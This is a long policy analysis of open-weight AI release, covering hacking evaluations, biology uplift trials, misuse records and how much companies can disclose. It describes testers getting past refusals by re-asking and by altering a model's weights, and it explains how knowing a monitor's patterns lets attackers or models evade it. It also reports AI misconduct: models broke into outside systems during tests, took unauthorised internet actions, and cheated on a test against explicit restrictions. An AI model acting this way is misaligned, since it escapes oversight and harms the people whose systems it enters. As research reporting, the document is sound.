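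A large software company can repair its products in four to seven months, but many organisations will not manage to. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites Papadatos, a critic of open release, who observes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Four to seven months is probably too short for a hospital to replace old equipment that no longer receives updates.

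Useful preparations take even longer in biology. Bengio and colleagues list measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling vaccines, but found little evidence on how well these would work against threats from AI. The lag may also be different in biology. AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

Once open models catch up, the ability may also become cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. Safeguards did little to slow the open models. V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

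The lag could also end early if someone stole the weights of a leading closed model. The thief would have the model's abilities at once and could remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of this kind as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

So keeping the best models closed delays the spread of their abilities but doesn't prevent it. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, seem to have accepted this for hacking. In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren reads a joint warning from their cybersecurity agencies as a sign that they no longer believe anyone can restrict powerful hacking AI to people with good intentions. That is a strong reason to prepare quickly, and the delay is still valuable because organisations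 need that time to prepare.

### The first open model across a threshold

Marginal risk is easiest to estimate when a similar open model already exists, because the assessor only has to estimate the small difference in risk between the two. If a model is the first with open weights that could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, nearly all the harm people could do with that ability counts as marginal, and the assessor has to estimate all of it.

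A closed model with the same ability is a poor baseline for judging how much risk an open release adds. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts, apparently the first open model to do so. Four closed American models had already done it, but the institutes had switched off their safeguards to measure their full ability. The versions on sale have those safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Its release therefore made the ability more widely available than a comparison of scores would suggest. The practical danger was still limited, because the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route deliberately built in for the attacker.

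Marginal risk depends heavily on the order of releases. If two companies have equally dangerous models, the first to release its model adds nearly all the risk, and the second can truthfully say that its own release adds little. A rule based only on marginal risk would therefore have to be strictest with the first company, when the least evidence is available.

Concordia AI and Z.ai propose basing the scrutiny of a release on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only simplified tests. This saves effort on harmless models, but a known pathogen doesn't become harder to make as closed models improve, so a model could fall well below the best of them and still be the first open one that can help a novice make a weapon. The framework therefore also includes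 fixed red lines, comparable to the danger level OpenAI used for gpt-oss, and a developer whose model crosses one would suspend its release.

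## Do attackers or defenders gain more from open models?

An open release gives attackers and defenders the same model, so its effect on safety depends on which group can do more with it. Companies have argued for both sides, usually choosing the one that suits their business.

Nvidia's July letter says that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need similarly capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. If the models are open, many teams can look for weaknesses and repair them. The argument is plausible for computer security, because nearly every organisation has something to defend and few could negotiate special access to a frontier model. Security companies would benefit too, and one, CrowdStrike, signed the letter.

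In the reply that Anthropic published, Amodei doubted that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers" and thought the opposite at least as likely. For example, he worried that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up the introduction of Covid-19 vaccines. He presented this as a concern that testing should settle, and gave no evidence that models could already provide such help.

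The letter makes a good case that defenders need capable models, but not that they need the weights. A company can give defenders hosted access and refuse it to attackers, whereas an open release is available to both. This only works, though, if the company recognises defenders when they apply and its filters don't block their work. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face investigated, its questions triggered closed models' security filters, so it used an open model instead, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Developers can relax their filters for registered defenders, as OpenAI does with a special hacking model, but the victim of an attack may not have time to register.

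### What decides the balance

A software flaw is dangerous from the day an attacker can exploit it until the machine's owner installs a repair. The length of that period depends on how soon each side finds the flaw, how quickly programmers write the repair, and how quickly owners install it. Skill and computing power determine how many people can take part on each side. AI can greatly speed up finding flaws and writing repairs, but it does much less to speed up installation at a hospital that has to test every update before installing it on patient monitors.

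Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. If nobody had found the flaw earlier, then

days exposed = days to install the repair − days to build an attack from it

whenever the first number is larger. Suppose, as an invented example, that programmers need 20 days to write a repair, attackers need another 30 to work out an attack from it, and a slow organisation takes 60 days to install it. The organisation is exposed for 30 days. Now suppose that AI cuts the writing to five days and the attackers' work to one. The organisation installs the repair 15 days sooner than before, but it is exposed for 59 days instead of 30, even though AI helped both sides.

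If attackers find the flaw first, however, every day that defenders save in finding and repairing it shortens the exposure. Developers can also search new code before they sell it, when no attacker has seen it. So capable models probably help defenders most with undiscovered flaws, and help attackers most with published flaws that many owners have yet to repair. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, predicted in April that attacks on published flaws would increase over the following months.

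### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by restricting the release of Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic researchers, reports that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The figure counts discoveries, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and the software's owners install the repair.

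How much of this required Mythos is disputed. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without it, and cited a claim by Aisle, a security firm that sells a competing product, that its own system outperformed Mythos in several tests. Epoch AI has less at stake, and its review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos was a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical benefit for finding them was unclear.

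If that is right, Anthropic had good reason to keep the model from attackers, since it was unusually good at exploiting flaws. The benefit to defenders is less certain, because they might have found many of the 10,000 flaws with weaker models, including open ones. Defenders can still use exploits to show which of several thousand reported bugs need urgent repair. The announcement also served Anthropic commercially, since calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises how capable it is.

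### The PHP emergency

An estimated 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. Security researchers found two critical flaws in it during audits with OpenAI and Google models, and on 21 October 2026 PHP's developers published emergency fixes, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to build an attack before website owners could update. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

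By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Attackers had therefore built a working attack within five days. It is unclear why there were no reports of wider use. Large sites may have updated quickly, the temporary restrictions may have helped, or intruders may have kept quiet about their successes.

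Closed models found these flaws, so this case suggests that defenders can do well without open weights. But the weights of GLM-5.3, an open model with strong hacking skills, had been public for almost two months by then, and the feared wave of attacks did not come in those first five days. That is mild evidence against the most alarming predictions about open models, though five days is a short time and the slowest owners take months to update.

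### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Z.ai (Zhipu) published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August 2026, less than five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on its own, and that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk (2026), a blogger who usually argues for running models on one's own computer, goes through their figures in *Open weights, no brakes*.

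In a test using known flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On 100 tasks taken from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 gained full control of the program in 4 per cent and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero, so Anthropic considers GLM-5.3 to have crossed a threshold.

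Anthropic's researchers also worked with the models directly. One had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. The session would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

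This second session is more worrying for slow organisations, because how long they are exposed depends on how quickly a known flaw can be turned into an attack. But the people directing the models were professionals who knew what to ask for and could tell a promising result from a useless one, so an amateur might have got nowhere in the same 20 minutes.

The team then tried three methods of getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated attacks, and the model complied in 64, 92 and 100 per cent of attempts. The most effective method was to alter the weights, which cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing, though Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need only about $1,200. The altered model refused between 2 and 12 per cent of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90 per cent, and did no worse on science questions. Other people had put modified copies online within days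 of the release.

Fasano and colleagues add that these attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. For two of the three methods, this is because Anthropic's customers can't use them. One requires access to the weights, which customers don't have, and the service doesn't allow the other. This is an advantage of hosting a model, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic trained Claude to refuse more robustly.

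Anthropic has an obvious interest in these findings. As Vonk points out, it sells closed models that cost more than GLM-5.3, and its report ends with a call for governments to test later versions of GLM. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the same abilities can help defenders, but they measure only the gain to attackers.

### Z.ai's case and the outside tests

Z.ai had set out its defence in August, before Anthropic's report appeared. It said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. Axios reported that in the company's own tests the model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests the ability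 to find known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both models at building exploits.

Repairing those 2,436 flaws would make many people safer, but Z.ai could have found and reported them all without publishing the weights. Releasing the weights let defenders search their own code cheaply and without sending it to another company, which matters to a bank or a small software firm. The saving can be large. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found the previous model, GLM-5.2, about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, at roughly half the running cost, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

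Z.ai had also taken some precautions, including its two-week delay in publishing the weights. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously justified a delayed open release on safety grounds. Z.ai said it had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. These measures are compatible with Anthropic's charge, because screening and monitoring protect only the version on Z.ai's servers, and the trained refusals released with the weights turned out to be removable.

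Two weeks is also very little time for defenders. Some websites still had not installed the Heartbleed fix after almost two months, and Z.ai reported flaws in hundreds of projects. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch within days by warning about open models whose hacking skills are close to the best. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but it has also published open weights.

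Testers who don't sell models confirm that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking, but they put it further behind the best American models than Anthropic's report suggests. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far and placed it about four months behind. It scored 61.1 per cent on the Chrome test, against 100 per cent for the best American model, and 9.4 per cent against 44.4 on another exploit test. Vonk attributes part of the difference from Anthropic's near-tie to scoring, since CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April.

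Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October and rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Irregular, a company that tests models for security, gave GLM-5.3 13 simulated multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

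In a separate test, Irregular's researchers planted flaws in well-known open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model had drawn on its memory of the original code in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined. It repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when the researchers had forbidden this. Remembering the original code makes a planted flaw easy to spot, but it doesn't help the model find a real flaw that was in the original all along. Scores on such tests may therefore overstate what attackers and defenders can do with the model. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models.

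GLM-5.3's failure to follow restrictions is mainly a problem for defenders. A company that runs the model autonomously on its own network needs it to stay within limits, such as leaving the payroll system alone. An attacker cares much less about what else the model damages. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom.

GLM-5.3 has probably helped both well-staffed defenders and capable criminals, and organisations that are slow to install updates are the most likely to lose. The model runs only on data-centre hardware, but anyone can rent that.

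### Why biology is different

The letter's signers made their argument about defenders in the context of cybersecurity and did not mention biology. The argument applies poorly to biology because a defence against a disease takes much longer to develop and deliver than a software fix.

| | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness | Attackers and developers can search the same code, and developers can search before release | Known pathogens already exploit weaknesses in the human body |
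| Making a defence | Often hours to weeks | Months to years for a new vaccine or drug |
| Delivering it | A download, though many owners delay | Trials, factories and clinics |
| What an attacker needs | A computer, some skill and a target | Materials, a laboratory and practical skill |

A better model may speed up the design of a vaccine, but it can't do much to shorten the months doctors spend monitoring trial volunteers for side effects. Programmers can also copy a software patch for free once they have written it, whereas factories have to make every dose of a vaccine. Some defences, such as good ventilation, protective masks and the screening of DNA orders, work without anyone knowing the pathogen in advance. But governments would have to put these in place before an attack, and a model does not do that for them.

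The last row of the table is the main argument against Amodei's fear. Written advice may not be enough to grow a virus, because the person also has to obtain materials, keep cells alive and notice when an experiment has gone wrong.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. One group could use leading language models, and the other had only the internet. Both attempted laboratory tasks that together stand in for the work of producing a virus. In the group with models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group, or four or five people in each.

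So few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected a difference on that measure. The group with models succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, a hindrance, to 2.62, a considerable help. The trial therefore rules out a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025, but a moderate one remains quite possible.

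Language models help novices far more with problems on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), untrained people answered biology problems on a computer, and those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle there. That is reassuring about amateurs, but less so about trained biologists who lack one piece of specialist knowledge, since they already have the hands-on skill.

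Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in the laboratory trial. Open models trail closed ones by months, so models that help about as much as those in the trial are probably already free to download. A new trial with late-2026 models would be better evidence about the next release, particularly if some participants had laboratory experience.

Biology also has fewer defenders than cybersecurity. Almost every organisation has computers to protect, but comparatively few people develop vaccines or track outbreaks, and most of them work for institutions that a developer can identify. The developer could give them hosted access to a model with specialist knowledge of pathogens, instead of releasing it openly, and lose little of the defensive benefit. Laboratories in poorer countries might struggle to get approval, which is a real drawback but a small one compared with the risk of giving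 everyone the same model. On biology, Amodei's argument is stronger than the letter's, even though nobody has shown that current models let a novice make a weapon.

### The record of actual misuse

One possible way to answer this question is to count the harm that people have done with each kind of model. The best-documented hacking cases involve closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on roughly 30 organisations, and had broken into a few. The break-in at Hugging Face also involved a closed developer's models, but the agents acted during a test and no customer had asked them to attack.

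Attackers have used open models too. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malicious software that used one of Alibaba's open Qwen models to generate its commands. CERT-UA linked the software, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. The software accessed Qwen through a service hosted by Hugging Face, which left traceable evidence. If the hackers had run their own copy, investigators might never have learned which model it was.

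The clearest harm from open models so far is AI-made child sexual abuse imagery. In *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet, reported finding thousands of AI-made abuse images on a single forum in 2023. It also reported that offenders could legally download everything they needed and work offline, where nobody could detect them. The image generators they used are much smaller than frontier language models and run on an ordinary home computer.

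Nobody can use such cases to compare open and closed models fairly. Anthropic could describe the espionage campaign because the hackers used its servers and it kept records. A developer of open weights has no such records, so misuse of its model is discovered only if the victim or the police happen to recover evidence. Closed developers also choose which incidents to disclose. Even with a complete list of attacks, a fair comparison would require knowing how many people use each kind of model, and nobody knows how many use private copies.

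Reporting bias makes open models look safer than they are. The list of incidents involving Claude may be long only because Anthropic looks for them and publishes what it finds. The list for GLM-5.3 is short, but we would expect that whether criminals used it rarely or every day.

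## How much can a company disclose without weakening its safeguards?

Companies can disclose a lot about their AI systems without releasing the weights. Anthropic, for example, publishes cases of misuse that show what went wrong, and companies can also publish test results and safety policies. But some details would help attackers, and companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company removed information for security or commercial reasons.

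### What each disclosure gives away

A company can usually reveal how well a safeguard works without explaining how to get past it. Suppose a filter catches 97 per cent of requests for help with explosives. Customers and regulators can use that figure to judge the filter, and an attacker learns from it only that repeated attempts might succeed. Publishing the requests that slipped through would give attackers examples to copy. Most kinds of disclosure contain some information that helps outsiders judge a safeguard and some that helps attackers get past it.

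| Disclosure | Who benefits | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Customers, regulators and researchers comparing models | Hardly anyone, if limited to scores; attackers, if it includes successful prompts or dangerous answers |
| Safety policies | Anyone who wants to hold the company to its word | Hardly anyone |
| Incident reports | Victims, and developers who might make the same mistake | Attackers, until the company fixes the fault |
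| Training data | Auditors, researchers and copyright holders | Rivals, and people looking for hazardous documents |
| Details of monitoring | Auditors, and developers building their own monitors | Attackers, dishonest employees and perhaps models |
| Newly found vulnerabilities | Owners of the affected systems | Attackers, until the owners install a repair |

Companies have little safety reason to withhold scores and policies. Incident reports become safer to publish over time, because attackers gain little from a fault that no longer exists. A developer can describe where its training data came from and how it filtered that data, but a list of the documents it removed as too dangerous would help attackers find them.

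Monitoring is harder to disclose safely. Cryptographers can publish a cipher's design because they build it to stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. A monitor that looks for suspicious behaviour has no equivalent of that key. Attackers who know which patterns it looks for, and how many warnings it takes before a person investigates, can trigger too few warnings to be investigated. A model might do the same if its training data included descriptions of the monitor. Yet auditors need these details to judge whether the monitor works.

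### What companies disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team based at Stanford University has run since 2023, gives companies one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy. The indicators cover how a company built its flagship model, what the model can do, and how people use it. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scored 13 companies. Seven of them, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*.

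The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford HAI, those two shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks. The average fell partly because the team had revised the indicators and added companies it had not scored before.

Developers of open models scored above the average as a group, but this is weak evidence that openness and transparency go together. Only five of the 13 models had downloadable weights, and one of the five was IBM's. If the other four had each scored 40, IBM's score alone would have raised the group's average to 51. The type of customer may matter more. According to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times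 as many points as the others for disclosing what went into their models, such as data and computing power. Business customers can ask where the data came from before they sign a contract.

The index counts disclosures and doesn't measure whether a model is safe, so a company could raise its score by publishing facts unrelated to safety. Stanford HAI found that all 13 companies shared little or nothing about the environmental and social effects of their models. It is hard to see how an attacker could use a figure for electricity consumption, so fear of misuse can't explain all the missing points. According to the index team, the large frontier developers get middling scores because they want to avoid ranking near the bottom but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

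### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models, which included some embarrassing admissions. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safety classifiers. Another commentary, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

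The evaluation group METR read the internal version, which contained material Anthropic had removed from the public one. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

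Anthropic had already told the public a good deal about this monitoring. The contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists sections on automated checks of what models have done, measures that block certain actions, and the limits of both. Withholding the examples may have protected the company, since a concrete failure could show an intruder or a dishonest employee what the monitoring misses. But it also gave readers of the public version too favourable a picture of the monitoring. Anthropic could have mostly avoided this by stating that the missing examples weakened its case. METR's reviewers did so in their review without revealing anything an attacker could use.

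Another passage of the same report had a similar problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company told the public that the gain was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

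The October reviewers worked only from the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or deleted any part of it. Anthropic deleted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions. But the public learned about the weaker monitoring only because Anthropic allowed it.

### Auditors inside the company

Companies can give structured access to auditors as well as researchers. The auditors publish their conclusions, and the evidence stays with the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees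 received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic kept the right to remove certain sensitive findings.

METR used this kind of access to study how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

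In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. The company's stated purpose was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast can treat that as a safety reason, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same thing.

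A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about these deletions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and refused to supply the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing. The company's reason for withholding the evidence is weaker here than it is against publication, because showing the evidence to a committee in confidence would not speed up any rival unless it leaked.

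METR's terms did give it the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something, and whether its findings depended on what was removed. Readers therefore know how much they are relying on METR's judgement in each case. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluators could state that nothing the companies had removed was important to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

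Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for its judgement to be relied on in this way. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The criticism about authority seems fair. But METR has published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, so the arrangement is worth more than the critics allow, though it depends on Anthropic continuing to tolerate it.

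### The cryptography findings

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic methods in some detail. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other improved on an existing attack against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Publishing them helped cryptographers, and it endangered nobody because neither attack affected any system in use.

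On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced more dangerous findings. While testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These methods use different mathematics and don't have the same flaws. Both companies brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

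Secrecy kept a possible method of attack from criminals and foreign governments while most of the internet still relied on older encryption. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Even naming the vulnerable algorithm would show anyone with a capable model where to look. Most system owners can start moving to the new standards without knowing the name.

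But they do need to know how urgent the move is, and the official warnings were confusing. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and cybersecurity agency, called the discoveries a significant threat, but in a joint statement the same day, it and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Bitcoin owners could not tell whether the flaws affected the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures. Outside cryptographers also cannot check the companies' assurance that the public is safe for now.

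The delay also puts messages at risk. VandeHei dates the private discussions to the summer. An eavesdropper who recorded encrypted messages in those months can keep them until someone works out the attack, and changing the encryption later won't protect them. If an earlier warning had led a hospital or a ministry to switch sooner, fewer of its messages would be exposed.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, wrote *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) the day before the companies' announcement. She considers careful disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to prepare, but she distinguishes this from slowing down discovery itself. She argues that cryptography is strong largely because experts have spent decades openly attacking it, and that nobody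 can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument is common among cryptographers.

The US government had asked the companies to pause this line of research, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. One worry among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. That is a reason to improve security, and possibly to do less of the research at companies whose security is doubtful. But neither step would stop a foreign laboratory from finding the same flaws independently, as Goldwasser points out. Anthropic and OpenAI quoted her in support of continuing. They did not take up her argument that the cryptographic research community should also be involved, along with the laboratories and security agencies. A few independent cryptographers, bound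 to secrecy, could check the findings without publishing the attack.

In ordinary computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and publishes the details after an agreed time, often 90 days. The deadline gives the maker time to fix the flaw and a reason not to delay. That schedule doesn't suit a flaw in the mathematics, because no single maker can fix it and every user has to change methods. Anthropic and OpenAI know exactly what is wrong and still expect to need months. They have set no date for publishing the details, so only they and the government will decide when the secrecy ends.

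### What the law requires

Each company that made safety commitments in Seoul decided for itself what was too sensitive to publish. Newer rules in California, New York and the European Union limit that freedom to different degrees.

| | Companies publish | Companies send to authorities | Companies may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger; summaries of risks from internal use | From the public, trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
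| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Much the same as in California |
| EU code of practice, published in July 2025 | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | The frameworks and model reports themselves; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | From the public, details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

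SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its disclosure duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that deletes something from a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it is less clear whether that covers a true statement that becomes misleading once the company deletes the evidence around it, as with Anthropic's monitoring.

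California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, as well as models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which its models broke into outside computer systems during tests. No one was physically hurt, so the law might not have required a report. Reports that companies do file are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will see only anonymised summaries.

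The EU goes furthest in giving a regulator complete information. The code is voluntary, but it is developers' main way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether they sign or not. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models who follow the code give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each one and generally bring in independent evaluators. The Act also requires a public summary of training data. Giving details of monitoring only to the regulator makes sense, because officials can use information that would be dangerous to publish. This works only if the regulator has enough experts to read the reports and can keep the reports secure.

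### Has disclosure changed what companies do?

No controlled study compares companies that disclose with companies that don't, so the evidence comes from individual cases, most involving Anthropic. The clearest effects are on the documents companies publish. When asked to report on themselves for the transparency index in 2024, companies each disclosed new information on about 17 indicators on average. The lower scores in 2025 suggest that such gains don't last without repeated requests.

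Outside review has also led Anthropic to revise its risk reports. In a 2025 pilot, METR (2025) asked for more evidence, and both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions. METR (2026) then reviewed two versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the second. In May, METR (2026) found that another report, on automated research, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. METR again expected changes to the public version. A better-argued report helps readers, but it doesn't show that the company ran its models more safely.

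The break-ins of 2026 led to changes in practice. Anthropic reported three of them on 30 July, and a month later its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes to its security. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute published a report about one of its own tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in nine of 43 runs. The institute had given models internet access as standard in its hacking tests, and has since stopped, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both organisations would probably have changed something even if they had kept the incidents quiet, so the changes can't all be attributed to publication.

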